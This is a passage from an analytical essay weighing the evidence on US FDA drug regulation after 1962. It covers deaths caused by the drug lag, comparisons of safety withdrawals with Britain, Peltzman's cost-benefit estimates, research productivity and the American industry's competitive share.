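| Deaths from a 19-month delay | 51,000 | 120,000 |
| Casualties avoided by regulation | 5,000 | 10,000 |

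For the last row, he listed every drug accident since 1950 with at least 100 deaths or disabling injuries. These accidents caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 injuries worldwide over 30 years, including about 1,000 of each in the United States. He estimated that if Americans had been harmed at the same rate as people in other developed countries, there would have been another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries. That is 3,000 more casualties per decade, so his estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 is generous to the FDA.

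Three drugs account for most of the total: thalidomide; a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere; and clioquinol, a diarrhea remedy that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. Gieringer thought that strict review could probably have prevented the Japanese disaster. He doubted that it could have caught the inhaler's danger, because the deaths came from overuse that nobody saw in clinical trials. He argued that even thalidomide might have passed further laboratory tests, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger.

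Gieringer's estimate of deaths from delay is decent evidence of how valuable drugs are, but it is weak evidence of how many people died because the FDA became slower after 1962. High blood pressure and stroke account for about three quarters of the lives in his total. He checked the stroke figures against surveys of drug use, and they agreed reasonably well, so the drugs probably did save about that many people. But doctors neglected these same blood pressure drugs for over a decade. Gieringer also says that most of the reduction in deaths came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA was still quick.

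Gieringer also uses different baselines for the two sides of the comparison. He measures the benefits of American regulation against other developed countries, which had regulators too, but counts the FDA's entire review time as delay. In the GAO's sample, Britain took five months to approve important drugs. If we subtract those five months, the estimated deaths per decade fall to about 37,000 to 89,000 for the 19-month delay and about 8,000 to 19,000 for the 8-month delay. The lowest of these figures is no larger than the number of casualties avoided. Gieringer could reply that many drugs reached Americans years late, not months. That is true, but how much of that lag the FDA caused remains in question.

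His other omissions understate the harm done by regulation. He leaves out strokes that disabled people without killing them and drugs that companies never developed because of the rules. He also counts only deaths as losses from delay, while most of the casualties he credits regulation with preventing are injuries. But he understates the benefits of regulation too, because he leaves out accidents with fewer than 100 victims, harm that nobody traced to a drug, patients who took a useless medicine instead of a good one, and dangerous drugs that companies abandoned because they expected the FDA to reject them. He warned readers to interpret the results with caution, and so much is missing on each side that the ratio between them means very little.

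### Oraflex and the drugs Britain withdrew

In 1982 the FDA gave the arthritis drug benoxaprofen, or Oraflex, fast-track approval based partly on foreign data, as critics had long asked. The drug turned out to be toxic and came off the market the same year. Gieringer counts 11 deaths in the United States and 62 in Britain, where it was sold as Opren. *The Avoidable Scandal* adds thousands of other bad reactions and quotes a British peer who called it the country's greatest drug disaster.

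Americans had Oraflex for only a few months, so its late arrival probably saved some lives. But 11 deaths, or even several times as many, would be far fewer than the deaths from a long delay to a drug like timolol. Some patients also said Oraflex had helped them as nothing else had. A single accident can show that fast approval is risky, but we need comparisons across many drugs to know how often caution does more good than harm.

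An early study, published by Wardell in 1974, concluded that Britain had suffered more harm from new drugs but still gained on balance from having them. He pointed out that new drugs caused only a tiny share of all drug injuries, and that patients who took an older drug instead would have had some bad reactions to it too.

Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, looked at drugs that regulators or companies had taken off the market for safety reasons between 1971 and 1992. Britain had more than twice as many as the United States. They interviewed regulators and company scientists, and used confidential regulatory files to test five explanations:

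- Britain approved more drugs, so it had more to withdraw.
- Companies deliberately took their less safe drugs to Britain first.
- British regulators were better at spotting problems after approval.
- The slower Americans saw the problems appear abroad and avoided them.
- The Americans had stricter reviews, so fewer unsafe drugs got through.

Abraham and Davis concluded that stricter American review was the main reason. Some of the best evidence for this comes from their work on anti-inflammatory drugs, the same broad group as Oraflex. They describe products that Britain approved, the FDA refused on safety grounds, and Britain later withdrew on those same grounds. In these cases the FDA had found the problem, so Americans weren't spared merely because their regulator was slow.

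BioWorld reports two more examples from a list by the consumer group Public Citizen. The anti-inflammatory clometacin, sold in France, led to 130 reports of liver damage, nine of them in patients who died. A timed-release form of indomethacin, sold in Britain and Germany, led to 717 reports of bad reactions, 36 of them fatal. The FDA had approved neither product. That may reflect the agency's good judgment, or only that nobody had pressed for approval in the United States.

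However, a 1989 study by Kaitin, Lasagna and colleagues, which Kazman quotes, found only a small difference between the United States and Britain in safety withdrawals among drugs introduced from 1977 to 1987. The researchers thought the difference was too small to show that delay protected anyone. The two countries introduced similar numbers of drugs, 204 in the United States and 186 in Britain, so the difference was small in rates as well as in totals. Much of the gap that Abraham and Davis found may come from years outside that period. They had access to files that explained individual decisions, which makes them more convincing on why particular drugs failed in Britain.

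Neither study can show how many lives American caution saved, because a withdrawal counts the same whether it followed dozens of deaths or a handful of worrying reports. Withdrawal counts also depend on how readily regulators withdraw drugs. A country with poor monitoring would have few withdrawals and might look very safe.

### Learning from patients in other countries

Even if slow review finds nothing new, a country that waits can watch what happens to patients elsewhere. Trials on a few thousand people often miss rare side effects, such as the practolol reactions or the fatal reactions that the antibiotic chloramphenicol caused in one out of 25,000 to 50,000 patients.

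The economist Mary Olson tested whether this information made drugs safer for Americans in *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag* (2013). For each drug that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004, she measured the time between its first launch anywhere in the world and its American approval. She then counted the reports of serious reactions, hospitalizations and deaths in the drug's first two years on the American market, allowing for things like how many people had the disease and how novel the drug was.

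Drugs that had been in use abroad for longer had fewer such reports. We would expect this if doctors and regulators had learned from foreign patients, or if the riskiest drugs had dropped out before reaching the United States. Long trials are a poor replacement for experience from actual use, because they still miss rare reactions and seldom enroll some patients, such as children and the elderly.

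Surprisingly, Olson also found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, even though there was no foreign experience to learn from. This held for both novel and less novel drugs. She suggests that companies may choose the United States for a first launch when they have an unusually strong application. If so, launching first is not dangerous in itself, but the FDA could not expect results this good from weaker drugs it approved just as early.

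Reports of bad reactions are incomplete, and they do not prove that the drug caused the reaction. Olson's data also leave out drugs that the FDA never approved, so they miss any protection that came from refusing a drug altogether. In an earlier study, Grabowski and Wang found no significant effect of launching abroad first, but they did not account for how long the drug had been in use there.

Abraham and Davis considered learning from abroad and decided it was not the main reason for the difference in withdrawals. This doesn't contradict Olson, because they were explaining why certain drugs never reached American patients, while she was studying reactions to drugs that did. Their period also mostly came before hers, and American withdrawals rose sharply after 1992, according to *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020).

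This kind of protection depends on patients in other countries taking the drug first, and the American figures do not include the harm to those patients. If every country waited for the others, nobody would learn anything from waiting. When the United States waited, patients in Britain and elsewhere bore the early risk and also got the early benefit.

### Which estimates hold up

The drug lag very probably killed people. Trials of beta blockers in heart attack survivors measured deaths, a strict foreign regulator had already approved one of the drugs for this use, and most American patients went without them for several years. The death toll was probably in the thousands and may have reached the tens of thousands. It is much harder to say how many of those deaths were the FDA's fault, since nobody submitted the beta blocker practolol for approval and American doctors could have prescribed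 another one, propranolol.

The claim that the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers killed 10,000 people a year for a decade is false. It applies one man's estimate for the optimal use of one drug to the whole class, and it includes deaths from years before anyone had good evidence of the benefit. Gieringer's totals are more careful, but we can't tell from them whether the FDA caused more deaths than it prevented.

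Strict review kept some harmful drugs away from Americans, and waiting seems to have made others safer. Where the numbers are known, the deaths avoided usually numbered in the tens or hundreds. A long delay to a drug that reduces deaths among heart attack survivors could lead to far more deaths than that. For a drug that works no better than those already on sale, delay causes few deaths, and even a modest gain in safety could make the wait worthwhile.

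Most of the avoidable deaths therefore came from delays to a few important drugs, and the FDA could have prevented many of them by reviewing those drugs first and keeping its standards for the rest. Kazman doubted that officials could pick the right drugs. He cited valproate, which the FDA had left off its fast track even though foreign doctors already preferred it for some types of epilepsy. But the choice is much easier when a large trial has already shown that a drug prevents deaths, as the Norwegian trial did for timolol.

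## Whether stricter review reduced the number of new drugs

Drug companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 from 1967 to 1971. Grabowski and colleagues, who give these counts, report that the industry's spending on research rose severalfold in the meantime. By one estimate they cite, developing a new drug cost $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. Critics blamed the 1962 amendments. If they were right, the damage could be worse than the drug lag, because some drugs would never reach patients at all instead of reaching them late.

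### Five explanations

Regulation was one of five explanations that people offered for the fall:

- The FDA's new powers made drugs more expensive and riskier to develop.
- Companies stopped introducing marginal or useless drugs and kept introducing good ones at the old rate.
- Researchers had already made the easy discoveries in the 1950s.
- Thalidomide frightened doctors and companies away from new drugs, whatever the law said.
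- Advances in science made safety tests more elaborate and expensive, and companies would have run them anyway to protect their reputations.

Sales figures count against FDA commissioner Schmidt's early view that the 1962 law had kept only unimportant drugs off the market. If that were so, the remaining new drugs should have sold much better on average than those introduced before the law. The 233 drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20 percent of prescription drug sales, or about 0.09 percent each. The 76 introduced from 1967 to 1971 accounted for 5.5 percent, or about 0.07 percent each. Sales are only a rough guide to medical value, since companies promote their drugs heavily and a good drug for a rare disease sells little, but this was equally true before and after 1962.

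Schmidt later accepted that the decline was real and argued that research opportunities were running out. New drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany, where the rules were looser. But this evidence is limited, because many of the new drugs sold in Britain came from American laboratories. Grabowski and colleagues found that a drop in American discoveries explained much of the British decline.

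The thalidomide explanation is harder to test because the disaster and the law came close together. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years." Gieringer points out that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect. This timing fits caution or exhausted research better than regulation, although companies may have expected stricter rules because of Kefauver's hearings.

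### Peltzman's price for the law

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to weigh the law's costs and benefits. He began by estimating how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Before 1962, increases in prescriptions and in spending on doctors were followed by increases in the number of new drugs. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward.

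According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the projection was 41 new chemical entities a year, but only 16 a year arrived. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. He also noted that the number of new American drugs had fallen 54 percent relative to the number in Britain.

Peltzman valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay. A patient who would pay $30 for a drug that costs $10 has a surplus of $20, which is lost if the drug never appears. On a graph, the total surplus for all buyers is the area under the demand curve and above the price. Peltzman estimated this curve from the prices and market shares of new and old drugs.

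The law's benefit, in this accounting, was that people wasted less money on drugs that did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would start high and drop as the doctors found out. He compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, both before and after 1962. He concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Seidman gives his totals:

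| Effect of the amendments | Per year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | $100 million gain |
| Fewer new drugs, and less information about them | $300–400 million loss |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | $50 million loss |
| Net effect | $250–350 million loss |

The table includes a loss of information because doctors bought less of a typical new drug after 1962 than before. Peltzman blamed the drop on the law's limits on what companies could claim for their products.

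Peltzman described the net effect as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. Reason (1973) equates those percentages with a loss of $250 to $500 million, which implies that Americans spent about $5 billion a year on drugs. The net loss in the table is 5 to 7 percent of that. In separate and much more speculative estimates, Peltzman guessed that delays to especially valuable drugs cost $200 million and that preventing accidents saved less than $50 million. Including these would bring the net loss to about 8 to 10 percent.

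Peltzman's $300 to $400 million is a gross figure, from before he subtracted any benefit. It measures what people would have paid for the missing drugs and is not based on a count of patients. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) misread it as a net cost in preventable sickness and death.

### What his critics said

Milton Friedman publicized Peltzman's findings in Newsweek. In early 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings, and the staff openly hoped to refute the findings. Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that was available in Britain but not in America. Peltzman answered that he was no pharmacologist, and that his case depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. The answer was fair, but it meant that no one could check the missing drugs one by one.

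The FDA told the same hearings that important new drugs had kept arriving at a steady rate for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the agency's idea of importance was highly subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change.

Nelson's objection was stronger when he asked whether sales could measure a drug's scientific worth. Peltzman said that if a drug was a real advance, "somebody ought to be buying it." Nelson then cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman's test for waste works only if doctors notice within four years that a drug is useless. The FDA's review of drugs from 1938 to 1962 found about a third of them ineffective, and doctors had been prescribing many of those for years. If doctors are slow to learn, steady demand does not show that the drugs worked. The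 lower demand after 1962 might even be a benefit of the law, because companies could no longer exaggerate so freely.

Peltzman also checked ratings by hospitals, expert panels for state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association (AMA). They classed fewer than 10 percent of new chemical entities as ineffective, both before and after 1962. The FDA's figure of a third covers all kinds of formulations, while Peltzman counted only new molecules, so both figures could be correct. Mulligan adds that drugs the AMA considered ineffective were more common before 1963 and lost market share after launch, as Peltzman's theory predicts. But they made up a slightly larger share of drug sales after the law than before it, which is hard to explain if the law was protecting buyers well.

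Academic economists were also divided. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) responded to Peltzman in the journal that had published his study, and Gieringer cites it among the challenges to Peltzman's economic method. James Jondrow concluded in a 1972 dissertation that the benefits of requiring proof of effectiveness exceeded the cost of the extra tests, though Gieringer objects that he left out the cost of delay. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, argues that without the FDA as a referee, companies that ran cheap, poor trials would outcompete companies that ran good ones. On that view, the law gave doctors better information, whereas Peltzman thought it gave them less.

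The most damaging objection is that his first step, the forecast, used only demand, so he attributed to the law the effects of anything else that made drugs harder to discover after 1962.

### Using Britain as a control

Martin Baily had already tried to separate the law from exhausted research in 1972. Grabowski and colleagues reproduce his equation, which he fitted to American data from 1954 to 1969:

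*log(N/E) = 4.708 − 1.337D − 0.0385P*

N is the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, and E is their research spending about five years earlier, adjusted for inflation. D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 afterwards, to capture the effect of the law. P is the average number of new drugs introduced seven to thirteen years before. If researchers use up a limited stock of discoveries, a period with many new drugs should be followed by one with fewer.

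The estimates showed clear effects of both exhausted research and the law. The coefficient of −1.337 on D implies that the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8, because e to the power of 1.337 is 3.8. But when Grabowski and colleagues added data up to 1974, the effect of exhausted research practically disappeared and the coefficient on the law changed to −2.26, which would mean an almost tenfold increase in cost. Because the estimate changed so much with five more years of data, it is not a reliable measure of the law's effect.

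Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain to show what might have happened without the amendments. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Any decline in research opportunities would have affected British companies too. Thalidomide had harmed far more people in Britain than in the United States, and British companies could use the same new safety tests.

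The table gives the number of new drugs that each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research, in 1963 dollars:

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The timing also suggests that regulation was a cause. Most of the American drop came right after 1962, while Britain declined more steadily. Then, in the early 1970s, British productivity fell by more than half as Britain's own stricter law took effect, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

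The researchers then put the British trend into an equation for American productivity:

*log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂*

T₁ counts the years up to 1960, and T₂ counts the years after. The 0.15 comes from British productivity, which fell about 15 percent a year. D measures how much further American productivity fell after 1960, on the assumption that it would have fallen at the British rate without the amendments.

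Since the equation uses logarithms, changing D from 0 to 1 multiplies the number of new drugs per research dollar by e^−0.85, or 0.43. Cost per new drug is the inverse, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Other versions of the equation gave factors of 1.8 or more. Even if we treat the British trend as exactly known, the reported precision of the coefficient allows for a factor anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.7.

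Grabowski and colleagues call their estimate conservative. They attribute none of the British decline to regulation, although Britain had tightened its rules in 1963. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the amendments probably raised their costs too. When the researchers estimated the trend after 1960 from American data, productivity fell by only about 9 percent a year, so using the British rate attributes less of the drop to the law. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, agree that the estimate is probably too low.

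The estimate could still be too high. The British data cover only two years before the amendments. The comparison also assumes that discoveries became harder at the same rate in both countries, which may be wrong if their laboratories worked in different fields of medicine. The researchers wanted to compare productivity field by field, but the data were not public.

Even on their figures, regulation explains only part of the sixfold rise in the cost of a new drug. They attribute a rough doubling to the law, and the remaining threefold rise also happened in Britain. They put the law's share at more than a third of the total increase.

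This estimate covers only cost, and the number of new drugs also depends on how much companies spend. If they had spent the same amount without the law, and costs had been lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, they would have introduced about 137 to 175 new drugs from 1967 to 1971 instead of 76. The law would then account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the fall from 233. The calculation is crude because the cost factors are for American discoveries and the counts include foreign ones. The law's share would be larger if it also discouraged research spending. It may have, since by one estimate the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972.

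If the law caused only half the loss of new drugs, Peltzman's cost estimate of $300 to $400 million falls to $150 to $200 million. With the $50 million for weaker competition, the total is still at least twice his estimated benefit. So his conclusion holds even if the objection to his forecast is right. It would not hold if he had also greatly underestimated how much money people wasted on useless drugs, and his evidence on that was weaker.

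In 1981, Steven Wiggins estimated the effect of regulation using only data from the 1970s, so his result does not depend on comparing the years before and after thalidomide. Gieringer reports that Wiggins found regulation had reduced the rate of new drug introductions by 60 percent, while Danzon and Keuffel note that regulation's effect on costs varied considerably between types of drug. The 60 percent figure is close to Peltzman's, but the two cover different periods, so neither fully confirms the other. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt, in *The Impact of Regulation and Reimbursement on Pharmaceutical Innovation*, thought there were no good data for judging how public policy affects drug innovation. His view understates the value of the British comparison, but he was right to the extent that no single estimate should be trusted on its own.

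### Proving that a drug works and waiting for a decision

The amendments raised costs by requiring more and better trials and by making companies wait longer for a decision. Most of the increase that Grabowski and colleagues measured must come from the trials and other research, because they counted the money companies spent but not the interest on it. In one version of their equation, they replaced D with the FDA's average review time, which by their admittedly crude figures rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months after 1967. This gave a cost factor of 1.86. The extra 20 months of waiting would not by itself nearly double the cost of a drug, since at 10 percent interest it makes an investment only about 17 percent more expensive. The estimate also includes the effects of everything else that became stricter in the same years as review times rose.

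Failures also became more common. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, and by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Even if spending per candidate had stayed the same, trial costs per successful drug would have more than tripled. Some of these failures were drugs that did not work, and the law was meant to stop them. Others may have been useful drugs that a company dropped because the remaining trials would have cost more than the drug could earn.

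Delay hurt drug development by adding to the cost of capital and using up patent life. Danzon and Keuffel report that about half of the estimated cost of a new drug is money spent, including on drugs that fail. The other half is the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of development. That forgone return depends on the whole period from the laboratory to approval, and the FDA's review is a small part of that period.

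An American patent lasted 17 years, including time spent on trials and review. A drug's effective patent life is the time left on its patent when the company can start selling it. A 1983 report by the National Academies gives averages of 13.5 years for drugs approved in 1968, 10.5 years in 1978 and 6.8 years in 1981. A shorter effective patent life gives a company less time to earn back its research costs before competitors can copy the drug. The 1981 figure may exaggerate the trend, since few new drugs win approval in any one year. The average may also overstate the loss for the most important drugs. Danzon and Keuffel describe a study by Dranove and Meltzer, who found that important drugs moved from patent to approval faster than others, as much because of the companies' efforts as the FDA's.

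Mulligan studied generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, to judge the effect of waiting separately from that of proving effectiveness. The FDA has already accepted that the original works, so the maker of a generic does not have to prove it again. Approval still took a median of 42 months in 2015. After the FDA made competition a priority in 2017, it approved an average of 73 generics a month, up from 54. Prescription drug prices had risen 3.7 percent more than other prices in the previous two years. Over the next two, they fell 1.5 percent relative to other prices.

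Mulligan concluded that consumers gained more from faster approval of generics than they lost through weaker innovation, which occurs because generics cut into the profits of the companies that invented the drugs. Slow review of generics had protected those companies from competition, so the result supports Peltzman's complaint about competition and prices more than his complaint about missing drugs.

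Mulligan's other case was the COVID-19 vaccines. He estimated that a six-month delay would cost $470 billion counting only American deaths, and about $700 billion to $2 trillion including the cost of avoiding infection. But he assumed the six-month length, and he does not say how much of such a delay would come from running trials and how much from waiting for the FDA.

For a typical new drug around 1970, a return to seven-month reviews would have given the company about 20 more months of patent protection and saved the interest on its investment for that time. The company would still have had to pay for the same trials, and more than nine in ten of the drugs it tested in people would still have failed.

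## Whether slower approval cost the United States its share of the industry

The 1962 law could have made new drugs scarcer for every company without making American firms fall behind their rivals. Critics who thought these firms had fallen behind pointed to work leaving the country. This part of the drug debate is the closest to the claim that reviewing AI models would make the United States lose its lead.

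### Trials, launches and factories abroad

The share of new American molecules first tested in people abroad was about 10 percent in the 1960s and still rising in the late 1970s. By 1979 Wardell thought it could be as high as 45 percent. Research spending moved abroad more slowly. Grabowski reports in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that American drug companies spent 5 percent of their research budgets abroad in 1961, 10 percent in 1972 and 15 percent in 1974. First tests cost little compared with the rest of a drug's development, so a company could run nearly half of them abroad and still spend most of its research budget at home.

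After the 1962 law, American firms also began launching most of their new drugs abroad first. Grabowski notes that no other American multinational industry did this, and the change was so sharp that regulation is the obvious explanation. Foreign markets were also attractive in themselves. Britain's drug market was a seventh the size of America's, but 44 major products launched there from 1968 to 1972 reached peak sales of $220 million a year, compared with $240 million for the 26 launched in the United States.

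American drug companies also moved some manufacturing abroad, partly because of a US export rule. They could not export a new drug until the FDA had approved it, even to a country that had already approved it. To sell a drug overseas before FDA approval, they had to make it abroad. But they had begun building foreign plants before 1962, and companies in other industries were doing the same to get around tariffs and defend their overseas markets.

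### The 1983 study

A panel of the National Academy of Engineering tried to measure the damage in the National Research Council's *The Competitive Status of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry* (1983). It first had to decide what counted as American. In the mid-1970s the company with the largest drug sales in the United States was Roche Laboratories, which belonged to a Swiss firm, while American companies owned factories and laboratories all over Europe. The panel therefore counted some things by where they happened and others by who owned them. These figures come from the chapter on shares, the National Academies' *Competitive Position of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*:

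| American share of | Counted by | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| World drug research spending | Location | About two-thirds, early 1960s | About one-third, around 1980 |
| World drug production | Location | 38%, 1968 | 27%, 1978 |
| World drug exports | Location | 30%, 1960 | 13%, 1975 |
| US drug patents | Owner | 66%, 1963 | 50%, 1979 |
| New molecules entering US trials | Owner | 72%, 1965–69 | 56%, 1975–79 |
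| Drug sales in the US | Owner | 87%, 1965 | 80%, 1979 |
| New drugs launched in the US | Owner | 60%, 1963–68 | 57%, 1975–80 |
| New drugs launched worldwide | Owner | 24.5%, 1961–64 | 24.5%, 1975–77 |

American research and production kept growing, but other countries' grew much faster. The largest losses of share were in work done on American soil. American companies' share of the drugs that reached the market barely changed, apart from a dip to 49 percent of American launches around 1970. Part of the production had moved to American companies' foreign plants, whose output rose from $0.7 billion in 1963 to more than $6 billion in 1978. The same cannot be true of research, because these companies' foreign laboratories accounted for only about 6 percent of world research spending.

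The National Academies' *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage* attributes much of the decline to broader economic changes. Europe and Japan had recovered from the war, and American companies were losing ground in most industries. Among the world's largest drug companies, the American share of sales fell from 61 percent in 1959 to 35 percent in 1978. The American share fell from 66 to 32 percent in chemicals and from 90 to 32 percent in metal manufacturing.

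The American share of drug production fell for reasons other than slower approval. Between 1965 and 1975, drug sales grew by 9 percent a year in the United States, but by 17 percent in Japan and 18 percent in West Germany, and many governments made it hard to supply those markets from America. France, in practice, admitted a drug only if the company made and tested it there.

The decline in America's share of drug research was harder to explain. Wages had not risen faster in America than elsewhere, and the U.S. government spent far more on health research than any other government. The panel could find no other industry whose share of research had dropped as far, and concluded by elimination that government policies, both foreign and American, were the most likely cause. In the mid-1970s, for example, when Britain set companies' drug prices, it let them count research as a cost only if they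 did it in Britain. The panel could not say how much of the decline came from the FDA.

Its comparison with other industries also has a weakness. The American share of chemical research fell only from 44.5 to 40.2 percent between 1967 and 1975, but the drop in drug research was sharpest in the 1960s, so the comparison misses much of the period in question. The falling dollar also made foreign research look larger in the 1970s.

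The law doesn't explain the timing of some other losses well either. Exports halved between 1960 and 1965, which is too fast for the main cause to have been a ban that applied only to unapproved new drugs. Lasagna and colleagues traced drugs on the American market to the laboratories that discovered them. They found that the American share fell from 76 percent around 1954 to 47 percent around 1973, a decline that started years before the amendments.

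### Whom the rules bind

The FDA's approval rules apply to any company that sells a medicine in the United States. Roche, a Swiss company, had to satisfy the same reviewers as its American competitors and wait in the same queue. Such rules can reduce every company's profits without changing which companies lead the industry.

Approval rules that apply equally to every company can still hurt domestic companies more if they depend more on the home market. Suppose stricter rules take 10 percent off what every company earns in the United States. A company that makes 70 percent of its sales there loses 7 percent of its income, while a rival that makes 20 percent of its sales there loses 2 percent. American-owned companies did depend more on the American market in the 1970s. In 1979 they held 80 percent of that market but only 29 percent of the world market. The panel thought this dependence was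 the main reason the rules hurt American firms more.

The handicap shrinks as companies become international. American firms were expanding abroad, and European firms were buying American ones. Bayer bought Cutter Laboratories in 1973 and Miles Laboratories in 1978, and Nestlé bought Alcon in 1977. These buyers evidently thought the American market was worth entering despite its rules. Some may have bought cheaply because the rising cost of testing had weakened smaller American firms. The number of companies introducing a new drug in the United States fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71.

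Rules about trials work differently, because they apply to research done in a particular place. The panel used cortisone to show how burdensome they could be. Under the rules of the panel's day, a company would have needed 20 to 30 kilograms for laboratory studies before giving the drug to patients. The original process made 10 to 15 grams from 1,000 pounds of raw material, so the studies would have used more than a million pounds of it. Abroad, a company could try several related compounds in a few patients each and develop the best one. Foreign companies already had their scientists there, while American companies had to send the work away from their own experts.

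Grabowski pointed out, however, that the FDA's preference for American trials should have encouraged companies to keep their research in the United States, since other regulators readily accepted American results.

The export ban was the clearest competitive handicap because it penalized only production in America. An American company could not ship an unapproved drug from New Jersey to London, even though a Swiss company could ship one from Basel. The United States could have ended the ban without the FDA approving drugs any faster for Americans.

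### What happened to the American share

The 1983 panel expected the United States' falling share of research and early trials to lead in time to a falling share of new drugs. In 1979 Wardell had predicted more specifically that the number of American-discovered drugs reaching the American market would drop substantially, beginning around 1984.

Grabowski and Wang (2006), in *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003*, counted all 919 new drugs first launched anywhere in the world in those years. They assigned each drug to the country where the company that launched it had its headquarters. They also counted "global" drugs, which reached at least four of the seven largest rich economies, and "first-in-class" drugs, which opened up a new type of treatment. Their counts give these shares:

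| | US, 1982–92 | US, 1993–2003 | Europe, 1982–92 | Europe, 1993–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new drugs, by company | 25% | 35% | 48% | 42% |
| Global drugs, by company | 37% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| First-in-class drugs, by company | 45% | 48% | 43% | 44% |
| Biotech drugs, by company | 47% | 52% | 32% | 32% |
| All new drugs, by place of first launch | 9% | 36% | 54% | 35% |

The decline the panel feared did not happen. American companies launched about a quarter of the world's new drugs in 1982–92, as they had in the 1960s and 1970s, and more than a third after that. Their share of widely sold drugs was even steadier. In an earlier study that used a slightly different definition, that share was 42 percent for 1970 to 1983.

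By then, Europeans were worried about their own drug industry. In *Industrial Policy and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Towse, 1995), the proceedings of a London symposium, the economist George Yarrow quotes a European Commission paper that reported signs that Europe's industry was losing ground to its main competitors.

Grabowski and Wang concluded that American firms had overtaken European ones in innovative drugs. In *Global Drug Discovery* (2009), Donald Light, a professor of social medicine, used their counts to argue the opposite. He pointed out that Europe still produced more new drugs in total and more global ones. He also compared each region's share of drugs with its share of research spending. In 2000, companies spent 48 percent of their research money in the United States, 37 percent in Europe and the rest in Japan. Europe's share of first-in-class discoveries was 1.22 times its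 share of the spending, and America's was 1.05 times.

Light is right that "overtook" is the wrong word, because American companies already led in first-in-class drugs in the first period, by 24 to 23, and remained behind in global drugs. He also shows that the count slightly favors America, because it leaves out first-in-class drugs that never reached the American market.

His comparison with research spending is less reliable. It counts spending by where the laboratory is and drugs by where the company has its headquarters. When a Swiss company discovers a drug in New Jersey, the comparison counts the spending as American but the drug as European. It also compares research spending in 2000 with drugs launched from 1993 to 2003, most of which came from research done years earlier. Because American spending had risen quickly, this makes America look less productive than it was.

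Light's figures are more useful for showing where research took place. Of the money companies spent on research in the United States, Europe and Japan, the American share rose from 33 percent in 1990 to 48 percent in 2000. The United States thus regained a good part of the share it had lost since the early 1960s, though the earlier figures covered the whole world.

The best evidence on whether the drug lag harmed American companies is where drugs were first launched. Only 22 of the 179 global drugs from 1982–92 were launched first in the United States, but 66 belonged to American companies, so those companies must have launched at least two-thirds of their global drugs abroad first. Over the next eleven years, the United States became the most common place for a first launch, but American companies' share of global drugs rose by only two percentage points, which suggests they had done about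 as well during the lag as they did after it ended.

### Thomas on Britain and France

The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas, rapporteur for the 1983 panel, had helped estimate the cost of the 1962 amendments. He later argued that demanding regulation could strengthen a country's drug industry. *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology* (1999), by Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues, summarizes his account of Britain. After Britain tightened its rules in 1971, fewer new drugs appeared there, several weak companies left the market, and minor products made only for British patients became rarer. The strongest companies turned to more ambitious drugs that they could sell around the world.

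France, by contrast, approved drugs on weaker evidence, kept prices low and favored local products. French companies could stay in business by making small variations on existing medicines, which would not sell in countries with stricter regulators or better alternatives.

Cockburn and colleagues rank the United States and Britain as the strictest countries, with Switzerland in the next group. Germany was less demanding, and France, Italy and Japan were less demanding still. If Thomas was right, companies from the strict countries should have produced more drugs that other countries wanted. Grabowski and Wang's counts for 1982 to 2003 make it possible to check:

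| Home country of the company | New drugs | Global drugs | Share that were global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| Switzerland | 83 | 56 | 67% |
| United States | 272 | 147 | 54% |
| Germany | 95 | 48 | 51% |
| France | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| Italy | 43 | 5 | 12% |
| Japan | 213 | 24 | 11% |

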